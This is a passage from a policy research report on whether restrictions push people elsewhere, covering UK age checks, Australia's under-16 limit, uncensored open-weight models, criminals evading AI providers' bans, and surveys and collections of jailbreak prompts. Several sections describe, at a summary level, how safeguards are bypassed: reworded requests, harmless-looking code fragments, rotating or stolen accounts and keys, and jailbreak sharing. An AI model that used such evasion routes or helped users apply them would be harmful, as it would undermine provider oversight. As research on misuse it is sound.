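Ford has no deterrence rates, so uses surveys of VPN use to suggest a ratio of 1.25. That figure appears to be the 40 percent of adults under 30 who use VPNs divided by the 32 percent of all adults who do. But VPN users are those a block fails to deter, so if young people use VPNs more, the ratio should be below 1. A ratio below 1 would strengthen Ford's conclusion, but owning a VPN is a poor guide to whether a 13-year-old will use it to reach a blocked site.

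### The United Kingdom after July 2025

In the UK, pornography sites had to have effective age checks by 25 July 2025, when the child protection duties in the Online Safety Act took effect. The rule covers the whole country, so no unaffected region can serve as a comparison. Researchers have to compare the periods before and after the deadline, or compare sites that complied with sites that didn't.

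Published figures for the effect of the UK's age checks differ widely. Pornhub said its UK traffic had fallen by 77 percent. Ofcom, the regulator, estimated that Pornhub's monthly UK visitors had fallen by 13 percent, from 11.3 million to 9.8 million, and that about a third fewer people were visiting adult sites each day. All three figures could be right because they measure different things. Someone who used to visit every day but now visits once a month and leaves at the age check still counts as one monthly visitor, although their visits have fallen by 97 percent.

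Pornhub's figure probably also includes people who evaded the check. If the site places visitors by their internet address, someone in Leeds with a VPN set to the Netherlands looks like a Dutch visitor. In a blocked US state, Pornhub's own records would show local traffic falling by nearly 100 percent, but panel members' time on the site fell by 54 percent. Of the three estimates, the one for all adult sites is the most useful for judging net harm, but it mostly describes adults.

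Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that by June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in the UK had age checks and ten more blocked British visitors, leaving 26 open to anyone. Among the 200 or so largest sites, about 90 percent of the busiest had checks, compared with a quarter or fewer of the least busy. The number of top-100 sites with checks has been falling since January 2026, because sites without checks have become more popular and replaced some of those with them.

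Ofcom also tracked 58 sites whose age-check status had not changed. Daily visitors to the sites with checks fell sharply. Of the 17 sites without checks, ten gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. But the average for sites without checks stayed roughly level, and the largest percentage gains were at sites that had been tiny, so these 17 sites cannot have gained most of the visitors that the other sites lost. The rest may have stopped visiting adult sites, used a VPN that the traffic estimates miss, or moved to some of the thousands of adult sites that Ofcom did not track individually.

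Ofcom has better evidence on children than anyone in the US. Between October 2025 and March 2026, it recorded the sites that a panel of 8- to 14-year-olds opened on their phones, tablets and computers. In a month, 8 percent of them visited a pornography site. Half of these children reached only sites with age checks, while the other half, 4 percent of the panel, visited sites without them and most likely saw pornography.

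The panel's children visited 257 different pornography sites, and 47 percent of these had no age checks. That percentage counts sites, not children or visits, so a child who tries many sites in search of an open one affects it more than a child who gives up at the first age check. One 14-year-old boy visited only Pornhub in an earlier round of the study, before the rule, and 25 different sites in the later round. Nearly nine in ten visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which fits children trying one site after another and finding most of them closed.

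Only five children visited pornography sites in both rounds. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites than before. Five children are too few to show whether total viewing rose or fell. The panel also leaves out 15- to 17-year-olds, who probably look for pornography more often and are better at finding it.

Children seem less likely than US adults to use VPNs to get around age limits. Only 5 percent of 11- to 17-year-olds told Ofcom that they had used one in the past six months to reach content or features meant for older people, though Ofcom warns that children may under-report this. They also had less need of a VPN, since a third of the first-page Google results for general pornography searches led to sites without protections when Ofcom tested them in May 2026.

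Ofcom concludes that age checks work on the sites that have them but "not yet at an overall sector level". It cautions that its evidence comes mainly from the first six months and that "no single evidence source provides a conclusive answer on effectiveness". The result may improve as Ofcom pursues the sites people move to. It has investigated the providers of 88 adult services, and 73 percent of these have since added checks or blocked British users. Reddit had similar success after 2015, when it kept closing the forums that replaced r/fatpeoplehate. However, Reddit controlled every forum on its site, while Ofcom has to fine companies abroad.

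### Australia's under-16 limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major social media platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram, to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Companies that fail to comply can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 just before the limit started and questioned about 1,000 of them again in March and April 2026. *Early days, early insights* (eSafety, 2026) reports results for the 803 who answered both times and were still under 16. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. The share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent.

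Following the same children shows why the two figures differ. About 13 percent had an account before the limit and none afterwards. Most of that group, 10 percent of all the children, still used a restricted platform without an account, for instance by watching YouTube without logging in. Only 3 percent stopped using the platforms. Another 37 percent had an account before and after the limit, and 5 percent gained one.

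Children who still had accounts could give more than one reason:

| Reason for still having an account | Share of the 357 children |
|---|---|
| The platform had not asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| Their account listed an age of 16 or above | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped them | 10.9% |
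| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN | 7.4% |

The main gap in Australia's age limit was therefore weak enforcement. Most of these children had no reason to migrate or learn to evade the rule, because the platforms had barely applied it to them. eSafety has an interest in this explanation, since it is investigating the platforms, but the answers came from the children, and academics at Stanford helped design the survey and reviewed the report.

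Independent researchers also found little change. In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) surveyed 408 people aged 12 to 16 before and after the limit took effect. They used a regression discontinuity design to compare those just under 16 with those just over, who should be almost identical except that the law covers only the younger group. They found no detectable jump in social media use at 16.

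The study could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had calculated that they needed about 450 people to be reasonably sure of detecting a 45-point gap in daily use, and detecting a smaller gap would take many more. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 percent among those over 16. The study also covers the ages where the rule is probably weakest, because a platform that estimates age from a face or from behaviour will find it hardest to tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old.

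### Whether Australian children moved

Three months after the limit began, the share of children in eSafety's survey who used messaging apps daily had risen from 40.5 to 52.3 percent, and the share who played online games daily had risen from 26.4 to 29 percent. Use of Pinterest, which was not on eSafety's list of restricted platforms, rose from 16.6 to 21.8 percent. This looks like the migration to messaging and gaming that Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, had predicted.

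But use of Reddit and the streaming site Kick also rose, and both are on the list. Messaging clearly increased only among girls, who used social media as often as before, while boys used social media less. If children were replacing social media with messaging, both changes should appear in the same group. The first survey also took place near the end of the Australian school year and the second a few months into the next one, when children might message their classmates more anyway. eSafety says it is "unclear whether these patterns reflect genuine displacement in response to the policy".

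Among children who had used social media in the past month, the share whose parents did not know about it rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent. Some children may have started hiding their use, and some parents may have assumed that the law had ended it. Children who keep accounts by claiming to be adults may also lose the protections that platforms give teenagers. Evading the limit while staying on the same platform can therefore raise the harm per hour of use, even though a simple count of accounts would show only an improvement.

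A teenager's decision to leave social media also depends on what other teenagers do. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues argue in *Why Bans Fail* (2026) that a limit this easy to evade works only if enough teenagers comply to make leaving worthwhile for the rest. Teenagers said that about two-thirds of their peers would have to stop before they would, according to the University of Chicago's summary of the paper. Compliance was far below that level, with nearly 75 percent of 14- and 15-year-olds not complying, according to Harvard Gazette's *Would social media ban for children work here?* (2026). Teenagers also saw those who complied as less popular, which leaves the more influential ones on the platforms. The researchers expect compliance to fall further.

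eSafety's survey gives some reason to doubt that prediction. The share of children who thought that most people their age used social media dropped from 85.1 to 74 percent, and the share who thought that those without it were missing out dropped from 43.3 to 36.3 percent. These are still far from a tipping point, but they moved in the direction that would make compliance easier. If platforms start to enforce the limit properly, more children would lose their accounts at the same time, and each would have less reason to go back. They would also have more reason to look for another service together, as Parler's users did.

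The regulator, eSafety, cautions that three months is "too early to meaningfully assess" whether the limit has had its intended effects. It adds that its figures are not a judgment on whether any platform has broken the law. Its researchers plan to question the children again over two years.

The survey also asked about AI chatbots, assistants and companions, which children who lose social media might use instead. The frequency of use did not change significantly. This is only weak evidence that tighter social media rules do not push children towards AI, because so few children had stopped using social media. Some AI services were also becoming stricter at about the same time, including the companion chatbot service Character.AI, which limited what under-18s could do.

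## Uncensored AI models: counts of supply and reports of criminal use

Researchers cannot see what people type into uncensored models on their own computers, but they can count the models people publish and examine the software people build with them. AI companies also publish reports about criminals they have caught, and some mention what the criminals did after losing their accounts.

### How many uncensored models there are

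Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload or download AI models, is the largest host of open-weight models. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs searched the site for 55 terms that suggest a model is uncensored and reviewed everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published. An AI model sorted the 17,727 results and rejected about 30 percent as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 copies compressed to run on ordinary computers.

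Many uploaders don't say whether their model refuses requests, so keyword searches miss some uncensored models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore recorded which earlier model and training data each of 17,104 models came from. Starting with models whose status they knew, the researchers trained a program to infer the status of the others from these links. It labelled 11,598 models as uncensored. The researchers then put 55 harmful requests to a sample of 84 of these, which answered 69 percent on average, compared with 23 percent for models with safeguards.

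| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads up to | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| Original uncensored models | about 2,950 | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Applications on GitHub | 229 | 1,643 |
| Applications classed as malicious | 14 (6%) | 411 (25%) |

Three-quarters of the 11,598 models are compressed copies. Without them, the total is close to the other team's 3,471, even though the two teams used quite different methods, so Hugging Face probably had a few thousand distinct uncensored models. Both teams missed models on other sites, and 10a Labs did not check its AI model's sorting by hand. Hugging Face already hosted more than 700,000 language models in June 2024, so uncensored ones made up less than 2 percent.

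### Why copies survive a removal

When Hugging Face deletes an uncensored model, it is usually responding to a complaint. By then, other people have often posted compressed versions under their own accounts. Some versions are also in a separate catalogue that lets people install a model with a single command. Lin and colleagues found a third of the models they studied on other hosting sites too. Anyone who has downloaded a deleted model still has it and can upload it again. One account with 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, and 10a Labs reports that copies of these models remain available elsewhere.

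The number of copies varies widely around the average of 2.4. One person's 192 originals led to roughly 1,800 copies by others, more than nine per original, so the most popular models are also the hardest to remove.

A host could achieve more by acting against the people who make the copies. Three accounts made 52 percent of the copies, while at least 1,055 people published the originals, most of them only one each. But one of those three accounts has converted more than 26,000 models, the great majority of them ordinary, so closing it would also affect many people with no interest in uncensored models. Other people could also take over the work, since much of it is automated.

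Removing a model from the main hosts can still be worthwhile. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that removal is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, even though motivated people can find the model elsewhere. Reddit's banned forums similarly lost the people who would not go looking for a new site.

### What people do with them

Lin and colleagues classified each model's purpose from its uploader's description. About 44 percent offered uncensored answers in general and 30 percent offered sexual role-play. Another 7 percent were for unrestricted coding and under 4 percent for hacking. Some models had several purposes.

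Many people who use these models don't run them at home. The team found 52 websites that used uncensored models, 37 of them for sexual role-play and 10 for hacking or malicious code. One role-play site had more than 14,000 active users and charged $19.99 a month or more. It reportedly offered role-play prompts associated with child sexual abuse, and when it began to remove them, some users found new wordings. The operator of such a site can see, delete and report what users do, so people who move there escape less oversight than people who run a model at home, although the operator may not use that power. 10a Labs also describes a commercial service that sells access to both mainstream and uncensored models. The service paid for an uncensored model of its own, and volunteers then made 73 copies of that model.

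The two teams disagree about how many applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, are malicious. Two security specialists on Lin's team read each project, and all 14 they classed as malicious were for sexual role-play or storytelling. 10a Labs used an AI model, which classed 25 percent of projects as malicious, a category that covered hacking, fraud, malware and content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 75 percent as ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The sample included 257 cybersecurity tools, which both defenders and attackers use, but only nine dedicated malware generators. The 25 percent figure is therefore a rough estimate of the share of malicious projects, and it doesn't measure how many crimes were committed with them. The 1,643 projects had received an average of about seven stars (GitHub's version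 of a bookmark), so most had probably attracted little attention.

Lin and colleagues also searched three underground forums whose sellers had promoted criminal chatbots before. The models' names appeared in 16,106 listings, but nearly all of these matches were accidental, and only 32 listings were about uncensored models. Twenty of them promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a free alternative to the criminal chatbots on sale. People who followed that advice were saving money rather than escaping a strict company's refusals. The low number may understate real use, because people can download the models for free without going through a seller.

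The best-documented harm involves image models, which neither count covers. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues).

### Whether people are leaving stricter services

The supply has grown quickly. Lin and colleagues counted 42 new uncensored models, including copies, in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. According to 10a Labs, new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. People leaving ChatGPT or Claude because of refusals could produce growth like this, but so could open-weight models getting better and easier to use.

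People seem to modify whichever good models are available. In early 2024, 1 percent of new uncensored models were based on Chinese models. By the second quarter of 2025 the share was 55 percent, mainly because of Alibaba's Qwen models. 10a Labs attributes the change to Qwen's wide use, not to a preference for Chinese models. Stricter rules at OpenAI might have increased the total number of uncensored models, but they wouldn't explain the shift toward Chinese ones.

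The timing also suggests that convenience mattered. People published about 89 original uncensored models a month for 22 months. In November 2025 a free program automated most of the work, and the rate rose to about 338. The growth in applications had already started in mid-2025, as the catalogue with single-command installation matured. Forty-three percent of the applications mention that catalogue in their instructions, and 14 percent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. 10a Labs concludes that applications depend more on how easily people can install a model than on how many models exist.

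This conclusion also rests only on timing, and something else in mid-2025 could have caused the growth. Neither team compared its monthly figures with the dates when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google changed their rules. Neither reported how many new applications used ordinary open-weight models, so applications using uncensored models may have grown no faster than those.

Download figures are a weak measure of demand for uncensored models. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model, but the ten most popular account for nearly half of the total. Most of those ten are general-purpose models, such as early releases by the French company Mistral, which count as uncensored only because they came without safeguards. Many people must have downloaded them for ordinary work. Only 8 percent of the models had more than 10,000 downloads. By comparison, *Open Technical Problems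 in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with safeguards, has had over 3 million downloads in a month.

The ratio of downloads of a modified model to downloads of the original would be more informative. If that ratio jumped just after a hosted service became stricter, displacement would be a likely explanation. A rise in overall use of open-weight models would be much weaker evidence of displacement, because people also switch to them to save money. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites evidence that US firms are shifting work to Chinese models because they are cheaper. It also quotes a developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading US model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek.

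Some evidence suggests that refusals create demand for uncensored models. Lin and colleagues found 1,390 uncensored models for professional tasks such as coding, medicine and cybersecurity, and they argue that developers made these because ordinary models tend to refuse sensitive questions in those fields. Some of those questions come from doctors and security staff with good reasons to ask. But the counts don't distinguish people who left a stricter service from any who never used one. They also don't show how many refused users gave up, so nobody can calculate a break-even multiplier from them.

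### What banned criminals did next

AI companies' own reports are the main source on what users do after being banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how threat actors can "hop between models". OpenAI shut down a covert influence operation in 2024, and the following year Anthropic exposed an operation on Claude that OpenAI linked to the same actor. The actor had apparently moved to another company with strict rules. Another banned influence operation, probably Russian, returned to ChatGPT and used it to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models.

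The same report contains one hint of a move towards less oversight. People using a group of Chinese-language accounts for phishing (sending deceptive messages to steal passwords) with ChatGPT also asked it what they could automate with DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. OpenAI could not confirm whether they went on to use DeepSeek or, if so, which model.

People may use a second model for reasons other than a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes threat actors who use different models for different parts of an operation, much as the extremist groups Mitts studied were active on several platforms at once. Many also had little reason to leave OpenAI's models. When the models refused openly malicious requests, hackers asked instead for pieces of code that looked harmless, which they probably assembled elsewhere.

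In most of the other cases, criminals stayed on a hosted service and evaded its rules. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who register accounts automatically and rotate through them to get premium access to models. Google had also found underground services that claimed to run their own models but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. *AI in the underground*, from the security company Sophos, describes sellers on criminal markets who offer access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and whose posts quickly attracted interest.

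Some criminals steal access to AI models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a market in stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude. One French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys. Another criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. One group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly connected its customers to a different model and stole their login details.

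Someone who uses a stolen API key still sends every request through Anthropic's systems, so the company can detect the misuse and cut off access. This is harder than with other misuse because the requests appear to come from the key's owner. Anthropic has less oversight of these users than of honest customers, but far more than of people who run a model on a home computer.

These reports probably exaggerate how many criminals stay. A company can investigate only people who use its own models, so a criminal who switched to an uncensored model and never came back would not appear in its reports. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says that its examples are not typical misuse. Even a larger published sample, of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, included only cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment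 of the attackers' techniques. To measure how often a ban leads to migration, researchers would need to follow everyone a company banned over some period.

The underground markets are better evidence that hosted models remain attractive to criminals, because sellers there could offer any model. Criminals would have less reason to buy or steal access to Claude if a free model worked as well.

### The capability gap as a cost of moving

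Someone who moves from a leading hosted model to an open-weight one usually gets a weaker model. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites the research institute Epoch AI's estimate of six months to a year.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a smaller gap for hacking. Its paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, tested models on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and on several simulated networks they had to break into. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months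 older. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

A hacker whom Anthropic banned in February 2026 could have downloaded a model in June that was about as good at short hacking tasks as the one they had lost. By then, AISI had seen some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever observed in two newer hosted models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an even larger open-weight model. Aspen Digital reports that British and American government testers found it better than GLM-5.2 at hacking but well below the newest hosted models. Criminals who need only the abilities available last winter therefore have much less reason to stay on hosted models than those who need the strongest model available.

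The gap between open and closed models also depends on the task. In OpenAI's testing of practical biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models. For theoretical physics, however, *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) describes open models as less useful in practice and repeats the estimate of a gap of six months to a year.

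These comparisons use the best open-weight models, but most people can't run those at home. About 41 percent of the uncensored models that 10a Labs found have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough for a laptop. Someone who switches to one of these is using a model that is much further behind than a few months. They could instead rent a server powerful enough for a larger model. The hosting company could cut them off, but it would see much less of what they do than a chatbot provider does.

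Counting uncensored models also understates how easily people can move to open-weight models, because they may not need an uncensored one. AISI used open-weight models as their developers had released them, and the models' safeguards hardly got in the way. They were also cheaper. A long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

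AISI treats the four to seven months as time for defenders to prepare before anyone can use today's hacking abilities without safeguards. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cautions that the time between two releases differs from the time a particular person needs to switch, and that neither shows when an attack will happen. A criminal without suitable hardware or skills may need much longer than seven months. The gap may not matter for simpler crimes, because sellers on underground forums built criminal chatbots on an open-weight model that had been on Hugging Face since March 2022, according to Lin and colleagues.

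## Jailbreak users: surveys and collected prompts

Criminals who lose an account may look for another way into a hosted model, but most people who dislike a refusal keep their account and reword the request or try a jailbreak. Because they stay on the platform, the provider can still log their requests, detect jailbreaks, ban users and fix the weakness for everyone. A scam email written with a jailbroken ChatGPT does as much harm as one written with a model on a laptop, but OpenAI has a chance of catching the fraudster who used ChatGPT before they write more.

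That chance may be small. A successful jailbreak looks like any other answered request unless a separate system flags it.

### How many chatbot users try

For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024. The sample roughly matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. About 36 percent used a chatbot at least once a week. The researchers surveyed these regular users and kept 906 responses after excluding people who rushed or failed a quality check.

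Respondents reported whether a chatbot had ever refused a request and whether they had ever tried to make it produce something it had first refused. Of the 834 people who answered, 351 remembered a refusal and 231 (28 percent) had tried to get round one. Those 231 were two-thirds of the people who remembered a refusal, and about half of them had tried more than once.

Another 107 people had been refused and never tried to get round it. Grosse and Ebert did not ask whether they gave up or put the question to a search engine or a different chatbot. At least 256 of the 906 used both ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, so many people already had a second service to try.

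Those who had tried could give more than one reason:

| Reason | People | Share of all 906 users | Share of the 231 who tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring what the chatbot could do, or its limits | 129 | 14.2% | 56% |
| Fun or entertainment | 121 | 13.4% | 52% |
| Getting specific information | 120 | 13.2% | 52% |

The paper reports each motive only as a percentage of all 906 users, which makes it look rarer among jailbreakers than it was. Nearly half of those who tried jailbreaking (111 people) did not say they wanted specific information. One person who wrote in another reason needed a gory scene for a book, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. The survey doesn't show what the 120 people seeking information wanted to know.

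Men were about twice as likely as women to have tried jailbreaking (32 against 16 percent), and people who rated themselves good with chatbots tried it more often. But a statistical model combining these traits could not predict who would try.

The 28 percent is probably higher than a security specialist would count, because it includes anyone who politely rephrased a question after a refusal. Some people may also not have reported what they did, although the survey was anonymous. Chatbots have changed a lot since mid-2024, so the share could be quite different now.

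In the UK, 36 percent of adults use chatbots weekly, and 28 percent of those users have tried to get round a refusal. That is about one UK adult in ten, and hardly any of them can be dangerous. Suppose that one in every 1,000 of them intends serious harm. Among 10,000 weekly users, about 2,800 would have tried and three of those would be dangerous. A company that banned everyone who tried would remove those three and about 2,797 others, some of whom might then move to a service with fewer rules. Their migration would not displace any harm, and the company would have lost customers who were only curious.

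Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of this behaviour. They suggest that providers could sometimes loosen their limits openly, in something like an experimental mode, which would also give curious users less reason to leave. They worry more about workplaces, where an employee who is only playing might get a chatbot to reveal customer or payroll data.

### How people shared jailbreak prompts in 2023

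For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people posted during the first year after ChatGPT's release. The prompts came from 14 sources, including three subreddits, six Discord groups and three prompt-sharing websites. Users had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The models these jailbreaks targeted are long out of date, but the collection still shows how such prompts spread and how long people stayed involved.

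The paper reports 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of similarly worded prompts grouped by an algorithm, not groups of people. Nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts, and these small clusters typically came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 largest averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues think the difference arises because people copy and adapt prompts that work, while prompts that fail soon disappear.

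Prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites about 23 days later. From September 2023, the websites supplied more than three-quarters of new jailbreak prompts. This shift happened without a ban on Reddit's jailbreak forum. The websites had made sharing more convenient, and some users had begun to package a prompt with a model as a ready-made service. Such services weaken oversight because the model's provider may see only the service's account, not the people behind it.

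One cluster of prompts that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The researchers found comments in which members asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, and just 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days. The most active account shared 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models such as GPT-4. The subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members at the time, but only 183 accounts in the collection had posted a jailbreak there. Most members presumably came to read or copy prompts, and a count of posted prompts doesn't measure how often they used what they found. Fortune (2023) described the people devising jailbreaks that spring as anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors.

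Shen's team also tested the prompts on six models, using 390 questions that GPT-4 wrote in 13 categories OpenAI's usage policy then prohibited. ChatGPT answered 41 percent without a jailbreak and 69 percent with one. Across the six models, jailbreaks worked best for political lobbying, legal opinions and pornography. OpenAI had reasons to ban all three, but getting a legal opinion from a chatbot is a different problem from getting working malware. This fits the survey, in which many evaders seemed to want nothing dangerous.

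Dolly, an open-weight model and one of the six, answered 86 percent of the questions with no jailbreak. People in 2023 could therefore have avoided refusals by using a weaker model, yet about 93 percent of the jailbreaks on the largest prompt website were for ChatGPT. Jailbreak users seem to have thought a better model was worth the effort of jailbreaking it.

### Attempts in recorded conversations

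People post the prompts they are proud of, which may differ from what most users type. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) instead analysed 2.2 million conversations from six public collections. Most came from ordinary chatbot users, and others came from the hacker conference DEF CON and a website where people posted their strangest ChatGPT conversations.

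The researchers used toxicity scores to find jailbreaks. They counted a conversation as an attempt if the user's messages scored above 0.5 out of 1, and as a success if the chatbot's answers did too. About 110,000 conversations, or 5 percent, were attempts by this definition, and a third of those succeeded.

Creo and colleagues then compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary conversations on 12 measures of complexity, such as how varied the words were, how easy the text was to read and how compressible it was. Three of the 36 comparisons showed a small difference, and the rest showed a negligible one. The largest difference was that successful attempts used somewhat more words. They conclude that there is a practical limit to how complex human jailbreaks get and that talk of an endless arms race is wrong.

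The definition weakens this conclusion. Someone who swears at a chatbot would count as attempting a jailbreak, but someone who politely asks for help with a phishing email would not. The most carefully disguised requests are the least likely to contain toxic words, so the method probably misses the most sophisticated attempts. Shen's team relied on users' own labels and found that jailbreak prompts were on average one and a half times as long as ordinary ones. Both findings can be true if most people try something simple and a few write elaborate prompts for others to copy.

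Creo and colleagues also report that chatbots' answers became less toxic while users' messages stayed about the same. But the entire drop came in June 2023, when OpenAI updated its models, and toxicity then held steady apart from a slight rise in the final month. The drop was moderate. A randomly chosen answer from after the update would be less toxic than one from before it about 61 percent of the time. The result also comes from a single collection, the only one that covered a long enough period. It is good evidence that one update made one company's models better at refusing, but much weaker evidence of a steady trend.

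### What users do when models refuse more

In that collection, users' messages were about as toxic after June 2023 as before. This suggests that many of the people who wrote the most toxic messages kept trying, since average toxicity should have dropped if they had given up or gone elsewhere in large numbers. But the researchers could not tell whether the same people wrote the messages before and after, and newcomers may have replaced those who left.

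Jailbreak writers seem to have worked harder. Shen and colleagues found that the prompts were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released models with stronger safeguards. After the November release, 39 of the 55 prompts they tested worked less than a tenth of the time, though edited versions of the most effective prompt often got through. One of the oldest families of prompts stopped spreading after October. OpenAI could weaken most of the tested prompts at once because everyone was using its servers.

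The best evidence on criminals comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026). They searched a large archive of underground forums for words connected with AI and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of them closely, and one read more than 20,000 further discussions. From late 2024, members grew frustrated with refusals and with jailbreaks that soon stopped working. Some turned to weaker models that they could run offline. These members clearly moved towards less oversight, but the study does not report what share of frustrated users switched.

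Hughes and colleagues found that most criminals who used AI relied on mainstream products, and that the safeguards on those products had a real effect. They also found that beginners got little out of AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts that circulate on the forums. A beginner whose chatbot refuses may therefore go back to an old script without looking for another model. If so, the attack still happens, and the refusal prevents only any extra harm AI would have added. Counts of uncensored models miss this response, as would a study that tracked people from one AI service to another.

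Forum posts may understate how many people leave, because members who switch to an offline model and are happy with it have less reason to complain. The study also did not cover state hackers or organised crime groups.

### When a jailbreak forum closes

Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak on 18 December 2025, when it had more than 229,000 members, about 17 times as many as in Shen's data. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, Reddit cited its rule against interfering with the normal use of the site and gave the community no warning. It also reported that members were filling Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, but it gave no figures. Around the same time, X changed its terms to forbid jailbreaking from 15 January 2026.

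Two days after the ban, someone registered a web address for a forum of the same name. It runs on Lemmy, free software for building Reddit-like sites. URLert, a service that rates websites for security risks, lists the forum as low-traffic, at about 1.8 millionth in a ranking of websites by popularity. That suggests few of the 229,000 went there, though it doesn't show how many joined Discord servers or used another subreddit.

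No study has followed the members of a jailbreak forum after it closed, so nobody knows how many kept jailbreaking, gave up or switched to uncensored models. The closest earlier example is JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which prompts worked. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes the site as active from early 2023 to 2024, while Shen's team found no updates after May 2023. The site became inactive without being banned, and no one tracked its users either.

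Research on other communities offers some guidance, but this ban affected members differently. Members of r/The_Donald lost the place where they did what Reddit objected to, while members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak lost a place to swap prompts. They did the jailbreaking on ChatGPT and other chatbots, where they still had accounts, so they could stop using forums and keep jailbreaking. Most had probably never been deeply involved, judging by the 79 percent of people sharing prompts in 2023 who posted only one. Casual members seem the least likely to follow a community to a new site.

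The ban may also have made jailbreaks harder for companies to find. Anyone could read the subreddit, including OpenAI's staff and research teams like Shen's, but many Discord servers require an invitation. A prompt that stays private reaches fewer people but may work for longer before a company fixes the weakness. If a tenth of a prompt's users followed it to a private server and used it as often as before, it would have to work ten times as long to cause as much misuse. The Discord prompts that members tried to hide in 2023 took more than three months to reach public websites, about five times the usual 23 days for prompts from Reddit or Discord. This suggests that the loss of visibility offset only part of the ban's benefit, unless the few who followed were also the most dangerous.

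## What users did when an AI service became stricter

Reddit's ban on its jailbreak forum did not affect members' chatbot accounts. When an AI service itself changes for everyone on a known date, researchers can compare what users did before and after, as they did with the age-check laws. For most of these changes, though, the evidence consists of posts by upset users. The best measurements come from Italy, where a regulator blocked ChatGPT for four weeks.

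### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. A full block is much harsher than a new filter, and the authority acted over privacy, not dangerous answers. But the block began suddenly and covered only one country, so researchers could compare Italy with neighbouring countries.

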